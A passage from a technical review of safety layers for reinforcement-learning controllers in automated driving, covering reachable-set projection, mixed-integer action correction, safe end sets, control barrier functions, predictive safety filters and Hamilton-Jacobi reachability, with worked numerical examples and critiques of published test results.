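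Measured times can grow more slowly. For a gene network model, Kochdumper and Althoff report 6 s with 12 state variables and 122 s with 48. That is about 20 times as long, whereas fifth-power growth would make it 1,024 times as long.

A car has to decide several times per second, so 6 s is too long. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore compute the reachable sets before the drive, each for a small range of starting states, and insert the current state and the action during the drive. The computation needed for this insertion grows only with n². The number of sets would normally grow exponentially with n, but a car moves the same way regardless of its position and heading. The program can shift and rotate each situation to a standard position, so only the speed has to be divided into ranges. For their driving tests, 60 sets were enough.

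The method can still reject safe actions for several reasons. The error set covers the whole range of actions, so the error margin for any one action may be larger than necessary. Moving an obstacle's edges outward can also enlarge its corners more than the noise requires. Smaller time steps, split sets and more exact calculations can reduce this excess as far as desired, but they take more computing time.

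### Newer kinds of sets

Recent work tries to make such sets tighter or easier to compute. The number of generators grows with every time step, so programs have to merge some of them repeatedly, which enlarges the set a little each time. *RAZeR* (2026) proposes a new way to merge generators for plain zonotopes. It could also help with polynomial zonotopes, since Kochdumper and Althoff's method encloses the smallest terms in a plain zonotope before merging them.

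*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) addresses systems that switch between different equations, as a vehicle model does when the car stops or reaches its top speed. With earlier sets, computation can grow exponentially after such switches. The paper's sets attach the polynomial terms to the separate modes, which gave tighter results with less computation in the paper's experiments.

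In *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation*, Zhang, Niazi and colleagues (2026) use recorded data instead of a known model. They compute the set of all models that fit the data within assumed noise bounds, propagate the reachable set through all of them, and narrow this set of models as new data arrive. "Exact" means that the set operations add no further over-approximation, but the result can still be larger than the true reachable set. The method covers linear and polynomial systems in discrete time. To use it for a car, a developer would still have to approximate the sines and cosines in the car's dynamics and account for the time between steps.

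## Projecting an action onto the safe set

With the polynomial conditions, the safety layer can test whether an action is safe. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the layer also has to find the closest safe one. This search is difficult mainly because a car can avoid an obstacle in several ways, such as staying behind a truck or passing it on the left, and the layer has to choose one for each obstacle.

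### The nearest action as an optimization problem

The layer first finds which obstacles the reachable set touches in each time interval, since only these contacts restrict the action. To test for contact, Kochdumper and colleagues enclose the curved reachable set in a plain zonotope, which is quick to check. If the result is unclear, they split the curved set along its longest generator and test the pieces until they prove contact or rule it out.

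The factors α, each between −1 and 1, again stand for the action, and α_a stands for the action that the policy proposed. For each pair r and each edge l of the obstacle, let L_rl be the set of all α that keep the car on the safe side of that edge. With z pairs and s_r edges in pair r, the layer solves

$$\min_{\alpha\in[-1,1]}\ \lVert \alpha-\alpha_a\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha\in\bigcap_{r=1}^{z}\ \bigcup_{l=1}^{s_r} L_{rl}.$$

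The union ∪ stands for "or" between the edges of an obstacle, and the intersection ∩ for "and" between the pairs.

The formula measures distance in factors, not in the accelerations and steering angles the car receives. Each factor runs from −1 to 1 over the permitted range of its input, so changing the steering angle by half its range counts as much as changing the acceleration by half its range. This makes inputs with different units comparable, but the "closest" action then depends on the limits the designer has set for each input.

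### Choosing a side of every obstacle

Programs that solve optimization problems expect a list of conditions that must all hold, so they need a way to express "or". Kochdumper and colleagues introduce a variable λ_rl for each edge, which can only be 0 or 1. If h_rl(α) ≤ b_rl is the polynomial condition for the edge, then, leaving out some auxiliary variables, they require

$$\lambda_{rl}\,h_{rl}(\alpha)\le\lambda_{rl}\,b_{rl},\qquad \lambda_{rl}\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{l=1}^{s_r}\lambda_{rl}=1 .$$

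The condition applies when λ_rl is 1 and has no effect when it is 0, because both sides are then zero. Since the λ's of each pair add up to 1, the solver must select exactly one edge per pair. A problem that combines such whole-number variables with continuous ones is a *mixed-integer program*.

Solvers usually tackle these problems by *branch and bound*. They first let every λ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier and gives a lower limit on the size of the correction. They then set one λ to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeat this within each branch. They drop a branch as soon as its lower limit exceeds the correction of a safe action they have already found.

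If the reachable sets touch four rectangular vehicles in eight intervals each, there are 32 pairs of vehicle and interval. Choosing one of four edges for each pair gives 4³² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Most make no sense, since a car behind a truck can't be ahead of it a tenth of a second later, and a solver can often drop these early. But Kochdumper and colleagues point out that mixed-integer optimization is *NP-hard* in general, which means no known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

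The polynomials can also make the remaining region nonconvex, even after the solver has chosen an edge for every pair. The solver may then stop at an action that is closer to the policy's proposal than its neighbors but not the closest overall. Such an action is still safe, but it changes the proposal more than necessary. Kochdumper and colleagues write that their projection always finds the smallest correction, but this is true only if the solver finds the global optimum.

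The speed of branch and bound also depends on how the program encodes the "or". The simplest method, *big-M*, adds a very large number to the right side of every condition that should not apply, so any action satisfies it. Kochdumper and colleagues use a *convex hull* encoding, which gives each option its own copy of the action variables. According to *P-split formulations* (2022), big-M produces smaller problems, but the convex hull gives tighter limits. *Mixed-Integer Reaggregated Hull Reformulation of Special Structured Generalized Linear Disjunctive Programs* (2026) states that tighter limits can reduce the number of branches the solver has to examine.

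Allowing several ways around an obstacle also means that a small change in the proposed action can cause a large jump in the corrected action. In the earlier junction example, where the safe accelerations have a gap between 1 and 5 m/s², a proposal of 2.9 m/s² is corrected to 1 m/s², and a proposal of 3.1 m/s² to 5 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex safe set, which rules out such jumps.

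*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains a convex set by placing a zonotope inside the safe set and making its generators as long as possible while keeping the zonotope inside. The solver then needs no integer variables, but the layer excludes every safe action outside the zonotope. At the junction, it would exclude either waiting or going first.

### The worked example, completed

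In the abstract example with the wedge-shaped obstacle, suppose the policy proposes α = (0.3, 0). This corresponds to the action (−0.35, 1), which ends inside the obstacle at about (3.53, 1.35). There is one obstacle and only the final moment matters, so the layer has two options.

Passing on the left would require a correction of about 0.86, measured in factors. Passing below requires

$$0.25\alpha_1^2(1+\alpha_2)+2.34\alpha_1+1.51\alpha_1\alpha_2-1.75\alpha_2\le -0.3 .$$

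Kochdumper and colleagues give (0.04, 0.2) as the optimal solution. But inserting these values into the left side gives −0.244, which is above −0.3, so the printed solution violates the printed condition. To find the correct one, solve the condition for α₂ at its boundary:

$$\alpha_2=\frac{0.3+2.34\,\alpha_1+0.25\,\alpha_1^2}{1.75-1.51\,\alpha_1-0.25\,\alpha_1^2}.$$

| α₁ | α₂ at the boundary | Distance from (0.3, 0) |
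|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.036 | 0.402 |
| 0.01 | 0.186 | 0.345 |
| 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.391 |

The minimum is close to the middle row, at about (0.01, 0.19), and rounding α₂ up to 0.19 keeps the point on the safe side. The correction is much smaller than for passing on the left, so the solver selects passing below.

The action follows from u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. The layer changes the action from (−0.35, 1) to (−0.495, 1.19), so the system ends at about (3.45, 1.11) instead of inside the obstacle. At that point, x₁ + 4x₂ is 7.89, just under the obstacle's limit of 8.

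The result also depends on the choice of units. A change of 1 in α₁ changes u₁ by only 0.5, so the formula treats a change in u₁ as twice as large as an equal change in u₂. If the layer measured distance in u₁ and u₂ directly, it would choose about (−0.54, 1.07).

The printed solution would also miss the obstacle, because the printed reachable set has a larger margin than this system needs. Under the exact equations, x₁ + 4x₂ reaches at most 7.97. A more serious error is the sign in the paper's general formula, which has −b_rl where the definitions and the example require b_rl. With the wrong sign, the condition for passing on the left would have a limit of 1.2 instead of −1.2, and the layer would accept the original unsafe proposal.

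### Extensions and their cost

The basic method holds one action for the whole horizon and treats the car as a point. Kochdumper and colleagues extend it to control a real vehicle and simplify it to run fast enough.

Dividing the horizon into two segments lets a car brake first and steer later, but the policy must then choose four action variables instead of two, because it has to output the same kind of plan as the layer checks. Sudden changes between segments can be uncomfortable and wear out parts. Inputs that follow a smooth polynomial over time avoid this but can reach a smaller set of final states.

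If the layer includes a feedback controller, the plan has to leave some braking and steering capacity for corrections. For example, if a car can brake at 8 m/s² and the controller may need up to 1 m/s², the plan can use at most 7 m/s².

Including the car's length and width makes the layer more conservative. The position of each point on the body depends on sines and cosines of the car's heading, so the layer has to approximate that position and add another error margin. The layer can eliminate a factor for the body only if the condition can be solved for that factor. If some terms prevent this, the layer has to enclose them in a zonotope, which may exclude some safe actions.

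The faster *linear version*, which uses plain zonotopes, measures the correction as the sum of the absolute changes instead of the sum of their squares. The correction can be much larger than with the polynomial conditions. In the worked example, the condition for passing below becomes

$$2.34\,\alpha_1-1.75\,\alpha_2\le-2.31 .$$

The smallest change that satisfies the constraint lowers α₁ from 0.3 to −0.988 and leaves α₂ at zero. The layer would therefore change u₁ from −0.35 to −0.994, almost the end of its permitted range. With the polynomials, it is enough to lower u₁ to −0.495 and change u₂ slightly.

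The layer can avoid needless corrections by first testing the proposed action against the polynomial conditions and switching to the linear version only if the action fails. An intermediate version keeps the quadratic terms and replaces only the higher-order ones.

*Constraint grouping* takes advantage of the fact that neighboring time intervals often produce almost the same condition. Kochdumper and colleagues give the example

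$$1.1\alpha_1+0.7\alpha_1\alpha_2\le0.3,\qquad 1.3\alpha_1+0.5\alpha_1\alpha_2\le0.3 .$$

They replace both with one condition that uses the average coefficients, 1.2 and 0.6. Each original coefficient differs from the average by 0.1, so the two terms together can be up to 0.2 larger than the average suggests. Subtracting this from the limit gives

$$1.2\alpha_1+0.6\alpha_1\alpha_2\le0.1 .$$

With α₂ = 0, the original conditions allow α₁ up to 0.23, but the grouped condition allows it only up to 0.083. Grouping reduces the number of integer variables as well as the number of conditions, which saves the solver more time than having fewer conditions alone would.

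The designer has to choose how wide a range of starting states is covered by each reachable set that the layer computes before the drive. Wider ranges reduce the number of sets required but make each set less accurate.

The car keeps moving while the solver computes the projection. To account for this, the safety layer can reserve a fixed amount of computing time, predict where the car could be when that time ends, and start the safety check from there. If the solver doesn't finish in time, the car continues with its last verified plan or carries out a fail-safe maneuver.

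### A model car and 2,000 traffic scenarios

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on a model car, in simulated traffic and on two simulated drones. They computed the reachable sets in advance for all four tests.

| Test | State variables | Inputs | Horizon | Stored sets | Average time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model car | 5 | 2 | 2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Traffic scenarios | 4 | 2 | 0.8 s | 60 | 0.043 s |
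| Drone in two dimensions | 6 | 2 | 0.5 s | 256 | 0.004 s |
| Drone in three dimensions | 10 | 3 | 3 s | 1 | not reported |

The model car was an F1tenth, a racing car about a tenth of full size that detects its surroundings with a laser scanner. The safety layer enclosed all the scanner's measured points in polygons, which it treated as obstacles. The policy had been trained without the layer on four maps similar to the test course. The car crashed into an obstacle without the layer, but drove around the obstacle and reached its goal when the layer was active.

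The car's own processor did the calculations, using the version that keeps the quadratic terms. The car drove at no more than 0.5 m/s, so it moved at most 7 cm during an average projection. A full-size car at 50 km/h would travel 1.9 m in the same time. The test shows the method can work with real sensors and an onboard computer, but it involved only low speeds and a single stationary obstacle.

The traffic test used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of motion planning problems. The ego vehicle was a simulated BMW 320i, and SPOT predicted the occupancy sets of the other vehicles. The car planned 0.8 s ahead, with two segments and a feedback controller, and replanned every 0.4 s. The policy had again trained without the layer.

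| | Collisions | Goal reached | Average time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety layer | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| With safety layer | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 0.043 s |
| With constraint grouping | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 0.035 s |

In one scenario, the policy without the layer changes lanes too early and hits a truck in the next lane. With the layer, the car changes lanes a little later and reaches its goal.

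Preventing ten collisions can account for at most ten of the 18 additional completed trips, so at least eight must come from scenarios in which the unprotected car neither collided nor reached its goal. Kochdumper and colleagues don't explain these. They also don't report how many scenarios changed from success to failure, so it is unclear whether the layer would increase completed trips in other traffic.

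The masking agents at the Aachen junctions completed only 25% to 30% of their trips. The roughly threefold gap between masking and projection can't be attributed to the method alone, because the scenarios were different and the masking layer required every plan to end at a standstill. The projection layer looked only 0.8 s ahead. In that time, the limit of 8 m/s² lets another car deviate by at most 2.6 m from its constant-velocity position, so the occupancy sets blocked much less of the road.

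### How much 2,000 runs can prove

The layer almost certainly reduced collisions in these scenarios. With it, all ten scenarios that had ended in a collision ended without one, and no new collisions occurred. If the layer were as likely to cause a collision as to prevent one, the chance that all ten changes would be improvements would be about 1 in 1,000.

But like the high-penalty policy's 10,000 safe episodes, the test can't show that the failure rate is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes a rule for when a side effect never appears in a trial. With n participants, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For 2,000 scenarios, the limit is about 0.15%.

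Such a rate would be far too high for a car on public roads. If a typical scenario lasts ten seconds, the 2,000 scenarios add up to less than six hours of driving, and a rate of 0.15% would mean a collision about every two hours. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, someone would have to run three million scenarios representative of real traffic without a collision.

The claim of guaranteed safety therefore rests on the proof, which shows that each plan avoids collisions within the horizon if the car model and traffic predictions are correct. With a horizon of 0.8 s, the proof does not show that the car can still stop afterward. The tests help find programming errors and measure how fast the layer runs and how often the car reaches its goal.

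### Comparing projection with a penalty

In the two-dimensional drone test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area. Kochdumper and colleagues trained one policy without information about the forbidden area, one with a penalty for entering it, and one with the safety layer.

Only the policy with the layer stayed out of the forbidden area throughout training. It needed about 400,000 training steps, as did the policy without any information, while the penalized policy needed 2 million. The penalized policy still entered the forbidden area after training. Adding the layer after training kept the policy without any information out of the area, but the policy trained with the layer flew more smoothly.

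A larger penalty might have worked better, as a high one did in the winding-path task described earlier.

The safe set in this test was convex, so the solver needed no integer variables. This is the main reason a projection took only 0.004 s even with the full polynomial conditions. A car in traffic usually has to choose between several ways around other vehicles, so projection may take longer there.

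### Other ways to correct an action

*Control barrier functions* are a common alternative. A designer looks for a function that divides states into a safe region and a potentially unsafe one, and the layer changes the action just enough to keep the system in the safe region. In a static environment, this can guarantee safety indefinitely. But Kochdumper and colleagues note that a suitable function is often hard to find, especially with moving obstacles, and that its safe region usually leaves out many safe states.

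*Model predictive control* requires the system to avoid obstacles over a limited horizon and needs no such function. For nonlinear systems, however, the optimization often cannot include noise and measurement errors directly, so a plan that looks safe may fail when the car is slightly off course.

The method most similar to the projection layer is RTS, from Shao, Chen and colleagues' *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020). It plans with a simplified model of the robot's motion and adds a margin for how far the real robot may stray from the plan. If the proposed plan is unsafe, RTS tries random alternatives and uses a safe one close to the proposal. Every plan ends with braking, and the method considers only stationary obstacles. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that when there are many action variables, random sampling often misses safe actions that exist.

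Projection and RTS were compared on a simulated drone that flies through a 100 m tunnel with randomly placed boxes. Both used the same trained policy in 100 tunnels, and both had to correct 5,078 of 5,760 actions. The average correction was 1.13 m/s for projection, about 7% smaller than the 1.22 m/s for RTS.

Kochdumper and colleagues argue that smaller corrections make the drone more likely to complete its task, but they don't report how many tunnels it completed with either method. They also ran their layer on the simplified model from RTS, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of using the full nonlinear model. With only three action variables, random sampling was still fairly effective. The difference between the methods could be larger for a plan with several segments.

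### Why the layer still rejects safe actions

According to Kochdumper and colleagues, their layer may also find no verified action when a safe one exists because the designer decides in advance what kind of plan the car may follow, such as two segments with constant inputs.

Using more segments can make this restriction as small as desired, but it takes more computing time. Measures that save time, such as the linear version and constraint grouping, make the layer reject more safe actions.

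## Ending every plan in a safe state

The projection layer of Kochdumper and colleagues guarantees that the car avoids collisions for the next 0.8 s. Suppose the car is driving at 50 km/h toward a stationary obstacle 15 m ahead, with no room to swerve. At that speed it covers 11.1 m in 0.8 s, so a plan to hold its speed passes the check. When the layer checks the next plan 0.4 s later, only 9.4 m remain, but the car needs 12.1 m to stop at 8 m/s².

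At the first check, the car can still stop in time, but its last chance to do so passes 0.21 s later. The second check also misses the problem, because hard braking keeps the car clear of the obstacle for another 0.8 s. By the third check, no plan passes. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can from the second check onward, it hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

A horizon of 2 s would prevent this crash, since the car can stop from 50 km/h in 1.7 s. But stopping from 130 km/h takes 4.5 s, and the occupancy sets of other vehicles can fill the road long before that. The planner can instead keep the horizon short and require each plan to end in the invariably safe set, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely.

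The masking layer for junctions meets this requirement by continuing every plan to a standstill. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) describes a less strict highway planner, whose plans may end while the car is still moving, as long as a collision-free braking maneuver exists from that final state. Requiring a complete stop within the horizon would severely limit performance.

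Some designers leave out the end condition. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that controllers without one often work well in practice, and that a robot generally can't use what it currently perceives to certify that it will stay safe forever unless it makes strong assumptions about its future surroundings. On the road, traffic law provides such assumptions.

### Projecting a whole trajectory

Wang and Althoff use the safe end set in a projection layer for highway driving. Their policy outputs a trajectory for the next 2 s instead of a single action. The trajectory has 50 steps of 0.04 s, and the two inputs at each step are the second derivatives of the car's acceleration and of its path's curvature. Controlling these derivatives instead of the acceleration and curvature makes the motion smooth.

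The layer then finds the closest safe trajectory. Leaving out the physical limits of the car, it solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{f-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{f-1}\lVert u_k-u_{\mathrm{RL},k}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=A_kx_k+b_ku_k,\quad x_k\in C_k,\quad x_f\in S_f .$$

Here u_RL,k is the policy's input at step k, and A_k and b_k describe how the car moves. C_k is the set of collision-free states at step k, and S_f is the safe end set. With linear equations of motion and convex sets, this is a *quadratic program*, which a solver can handle quickly and without integer variables. The formula weights every input equally, although a change in the first input moves the car's final position much further than an equal change in the last one.

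Every 0.4 s, the layer uses SPOT to predict the occupancy sets of the other vehicles for the next 2 s. The layer also treats the edges of the road as obstacles, so a trajectory that avoids all obstacles stays on the road.

Next, the layer computes the safe end set from the braking sets of all lanes that lead to the goal. If the car changes lanes, it must also leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind it in the new lane. If it ends the plan between two lanes, it must keep safe distances in both. The car must be parallel to the lane at the end of the plan, because the braking formula assumes it can brake along the lane.

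Wang and Althoff leave out the states from which the car could escape only by swerving. This makes the layer more cautious but doesn't weaken the guarantee. They justify the omission by showing that the set of states that are safe by swerving is on average smaller than the braking set. However, the layer loses the swerving states that lie outside the braking set, and comparing the sizes of the two sets doesn't show how many of those there are.

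### Driving corridors

The layer also has to compute where the ego vehicle can go. It starts with the car's current position and speed, including measurement errors, and finds everything the car could reach in one step. It removes the positions that overlap with an occupancy set and repeats the calculation from what remains. The remaining positions at each step form the *drivable area*.

Other vehicles can split this area into pieces. For example, if a truck is ahead, one piece may lie behind it and another beside it in the next lane. A *driving corridor* is a chain of connected pieces, one for each time step. The choice of corridor determines the side on which the car passes each obstacle. Kochdumper and colleagues make this choice with integer variables.

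The layer keeps only the corridors that reach the safe end set. It sorts them by how close they end to the policy's target lateral position and works through them in that order. For each corridor, it solves a quadratic program for the motion along the road, then another for the motion across it.

It solves the two programs separately because the car's sideways speed is roughly its speed multiplied by its angle to the lane. If both are unknown, their product makes the equations nonlinear. The first program fixes the speed at every step, so the speed is a known number in the second. The grip available for steering is also known by then, because it depends on how hard the car brakes.

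This split saves time, but the resulting trajectory is the closest to the policy's proposal only among those that use the chosen corridor and speeds. Another combination of speed and steering might be closer. There may also be no safe way to steer at the chosen speeds, even when there is one at a different speed.

### Making the end set convex

The safe end set consists of combinations of position and speed, and it can have a dent where another vehicle follows behind. Suppose the ego vehicle moves in front of a car driving at 30 m/s. Both can brake at 10 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 s. If the ego vehicle drives at v, the gap between them must be at least

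$$9+\frac{900-v^2}{20}\ \text{meters}.$$

The required gap is 9 m at 30 m/s and 34 m at 20 m/s. A convex set that contains these two states must also contain their midpoint, a gap of 21.5 m at 25 m/s. That state is unsafe because the required gap at 25 m/s is 22.75 m.

Wang and Althoff replace the curved edge with a straight line through its two ends and shift the line until it no longer cuts into the unsafe region. In the example, the line has to move forward by 1.25 m, so at 20 m/s the ego vehicle needs a gap of 35.25 m instead of 34 m.

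On recorded highway traffic, the convex set kept 92% of the original area on average and took 2.2 ms to compute. A general method for finding convex regions kept 91% and took 186 ms. The faster method works only for sets of this shape, so a layer that included swerving would need a more general one.

### When no safe trajectory is found

The quadratic program may have no solution, for instance because another driver has broken a rule. The car then continues on its previous trajectory, which ends in a safe state, while the layer keeps searching for a new trajectory. If the layer finds none before the previous trajectory ends, it hands control to an emergency planner.

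In the tests, this planner either braked fully to avoid the vehicle ahead or accelerated fully to get away from the one behind. Wang and Althoff offer no proof for this rule. They point out that a safe maneuver may still exist at that moment, because making the end set convex removes some safe states.

### Tests on German highways

The tests use highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German highways. Wang and Althoff converted it into 2,816 scenarios of 40 s each. As in the Aachen tests, the ego vehicle replaces a recorded car.

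In the first test, the layer received random actions instead of a trained policy's. In 16.5% of the scenarios, it found no safe motion along the road from the starting state, and in another 1.1% it found no safe steering. The recorded drivers had been in these situations and driven on, so real traffic often puts a car in a state where the guarantee can't begin. With random actions, the car reached its goal in 23.8% of the scenarios and ran out of time in 47.1%.

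The remaining 11.5% of runs, or 14% of those that had a safe start, ended in collisions that the paper attributes to other vehicles. Many of these collisions probably happened because recorded cars follow their old paths even if the ego vehicle is in the way. The ego vehicle was driven at random, so it often moved differently from the driver it replaced.

Wang and Althoff removed the scenarios with no safe motion along the road, which left 2,352. They trained one agent with the layer and one without it. The agent with the layer never caused a collision or left the road during training. The other agent crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of its training, and its learning curve rose much more slowly.

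The prototype was too slow to control a car in real time. One cycle took 473 ms on average on a server, but the car needs a new trajectory every 400 ms.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the occupancy sets | 185 ms |
| Computing the safe end set | 43 ms |
| Finding corridors along the road | 107 ms |
| Optimizing the motion along the road | 44 ms |
| Finding corridors across the road | 4 ms |
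| Optimizing the motion across the road | 68 ms |
| Whole cycle, including overhead | 473 ms |

Wang and Althoff expect the program to run faster entirely in C++ than partly through Python. An average of 400 ms would still not be enough, because every cycle has to finish in time.

The tests also assume that the car can brake at 11.5 m/s². Most vehicles are not designed to brake that hard, so they would have to keep larger distances from slower traffic.

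These results are evidence for highways only, although Wang and Althoff describe the method as suitable for arbitrary traffic situations. The recordings contain no junctions, and the end set accounts for vehicles ahead and behind but not for crossing traffic.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures how far the car is from the edge of a safe set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. At every moment, the layer allows only actions u that satisfy

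$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x),$$

where γ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. If the car starts inside the set and always has an action that satisfies the condition, it never leaves the set.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to combine barrier functions with reinforcement learning. Its method learns the unknown part of the system's dynamics while running, and its safety guarantee holds with high probability. The method was tested on an inverted pendulum and on a car following others.

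On a highway, the safe braking distance can supply the function h. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, defines h as the gap to the car ahead minus the safe distance. The reaction time is zero, and both cars can brake equally hard, at a. If the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the condition becomes

$$u\le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right),$$

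where u is now the ego vehicle's acceleration and v its speed.

For example, at a speed of 20 m/s, with a braking limit of 8 m/s² and Wang's value of 3 per second for γ, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² if the gap is 10 m longer than the safe distance. If the gap is 2 m longer, the vehicle must brake at 5.6 m/s² or harder. If the gap equals the safe distance, it must brake at the full 8 m/s².

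Each condition is linear in the car's acceleration and turning rate, so finding the closest safe action means solving a small quadratic program. If another driver cuts in illegally and no action can bring the car back into the safe set within one step, the layer allows the car to return more slowly.

On test scenarios from highD, Wang's agent with the layer caused no collisions and reached its goal in 93% of cases. An agent without it collided in 3% and reached its goal in 83%. In a traffic simulator where the other cars react, the layer again prevented all collisions, but the share of completed trips fell from 88% to 69%.

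This layer became less safe at longer horizons when Wang and Althoff tested it with random actions at 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 s. It was designed to correct one action at a time. For longer plans, they estimated the car's later states and applied the barrier conditions to each of them, while predicting that vehicles ahead would brake but not change lanes. The comparison therefore shows that this extension is unsuitable for long plans, not that barrier functions fail when a car can recompute its action at every step.

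### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* checks the policy's next action by searching for a backup plan that starts with it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_{\mathrm{RL}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1,\dots,x_{N-1}\ \text{safe},\quad x_N\in S_f .$$

Only the first input has to be close to the policy's proposal. The later inputs may differ completely from what the policy would do, since they only have to reach the safe end set S_f. If a plan exists that begins with the proposed input, the filter leaves that input unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that allows a plan.

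With steps of 0.1 s, such a filter would have let the car in the first example hold its speed for two steps, leaving 12.2 m to the obstacle. A third step at that speed would have left only 10.8 m, less than the 12.1 m needed to stop, so the filter would have made the car brake at about 7 m/s² in the third step and at 8 m/s² after that. The car would have stopped just before the obstacle.

If the filter finds no new plan, the car follows the previous one to its end set, where a simpler controller keeps it safe. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain that the end set can be small and simple because the planned maneuver extends the range of states from which the car can reach it. But the filter has to solve an optimization problem at each step, and this problem is not convex for nonlinear systems.

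With a perfect model, the filter guarantees safety at all future times. Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover models learned from data, for which the filter guarantees that the probability of never violating a limit is at least a value the designer chooses. The filter tightens the limits more for later steps in the plan, because predictions become less certain.

Small errors in the model can still leave the filter without a solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second optimization problem that always has a solution because it permits violations and minimizes them. It steers the system back to states where the original filter works, but the system may violate its safety limits in the meantime.

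In traffic, the end set is safe only if other drivers behave as assumed after the plan ends. The proof in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) assumes that a fallback such as controlled braking keeps the car safe from the end state onward, and that human drivers do nothing extremely irrational or hostile beyond the planning horizon. One of the paper's theorems also requires predictions about other drivers to stay unchanged for longer than that horizon.

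### Working backward from a collision

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* starts with the states in which two vehicles collide and works backward to find every state from which the ego vehicle can't prevent this. It treats driving as a game. The ego vehicle tries to keep the other vehicle as far away as possible, while the other vehicle tries to get as close as possible. The result is a value for each state x,

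$$V(x)=\sup_{u}\ \inf_{u_h}\ \min_{0\le\tau\le T}\ l\bigl(x(\tau)\bigr),$$

where u and u_h are the maneuvers of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle, and l is the distance between them minus the distance at which they would touch. If V is positive, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision for the time T, whatever the other vehicle does within its assumed limits.

This calculation is less cautious than planning around occupancy sets because it accounts for the ego vehicle's reactions. If an oncoming car could drift to either side, its occupancy set covers both sides, and a fixed plan has to avoid both. In the game, the ego vehicle can wait to see which way the other car goes and then pass on the free side.

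The main drawback is computing time, because the program has to calculate V for a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Schoellig and colleagues note that looking up the result during operation takes little computing time.

With a finite T, the method has the same problem as the 0.8 s plan, because V doesn't cover what happens after T. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the values may stop changing as T grows. If they do, the states with a value of at least zero form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely under the assumed limits. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) requires plans to end in such a set, which keeps the system safe however short the plans are.

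*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an automated car making a U-turn in front of oncoming traffic. A diffusion model, which gradually turns random control sequences into useful ones, proposes a trajectory. The values from the game guide this process away from dangerous states. A barrier condition based on the same values then corrects the first action before the car carries it out.

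Each game involves the ego vehicle and one other vehicle and has five state variables: two for their relative position, one for the angle between them and one for each speed. The grid has about 41 million points, and the program took about three hours to compute the values before the tests.

Yang and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials at quarter scale, with two oncoming vehicles that yielded, ignored the ego vehicle or accelerated to block it. DualShield completed every U-turn without a collision. A diffusion planner of the same type, whose only safeguard was a penalty for coming too close, collided in 10% of trials. Another planner that used the game's values also avoided collisions but completed only 80% of the turns. This suggests that the values prevented collisions and the diffusion model helped the car finish its turn. DualShield took 0.78 s to plan each step, which covers only 0.1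 s of driving.

Despite its perfect record, DualShield has a narrow formal guarantee. A positive value means that the ego vehicle can avoid one other vehicle for 1 s, as long as that vehicle turns at no more than 10 degrees per second and accelerates or brakes at no more than 1 m/s² on the scaled-down road. The ego vehicle has the same braking limit, so it needs 2 s to stop from 2 m/s. A state that is safe for 1 s may lead only to states that are not safe for another 1 s, unless the values have stopped changing by 1 s.

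The games also consider each vehicle separately, so an action that avoids one car may be unsafe with respect to another. The shield may violate the safety condition at a very high penalty, so that its optimization always has a solution. The car therefore always has an action to carry out, but it may not be a safe one.

### Returning to states the policy can handle

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) defines safety relative to a particular trained policy. The policy's *feasible set* contains the states from which it would keep the car safe forever without help. Its *recoverable set* contains the states outside the feasible set from which a correction can bring the car back safely within a limited time.

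One method leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second one to correct its output. The second network acts only in recoverable states and stops once the car is back in the feasible set. A safe state that would require a different way of driving from then on doesn't count as recoverable, because the original policy would fail again.

Guan and Li prove that the car remains safe if every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. The proof assumes that the car's current state and action fully determine its next state, and that the program has an exact description of both sets. If another driver's sudden move puts the car outside both sets, the theorem does not guarantee safety.

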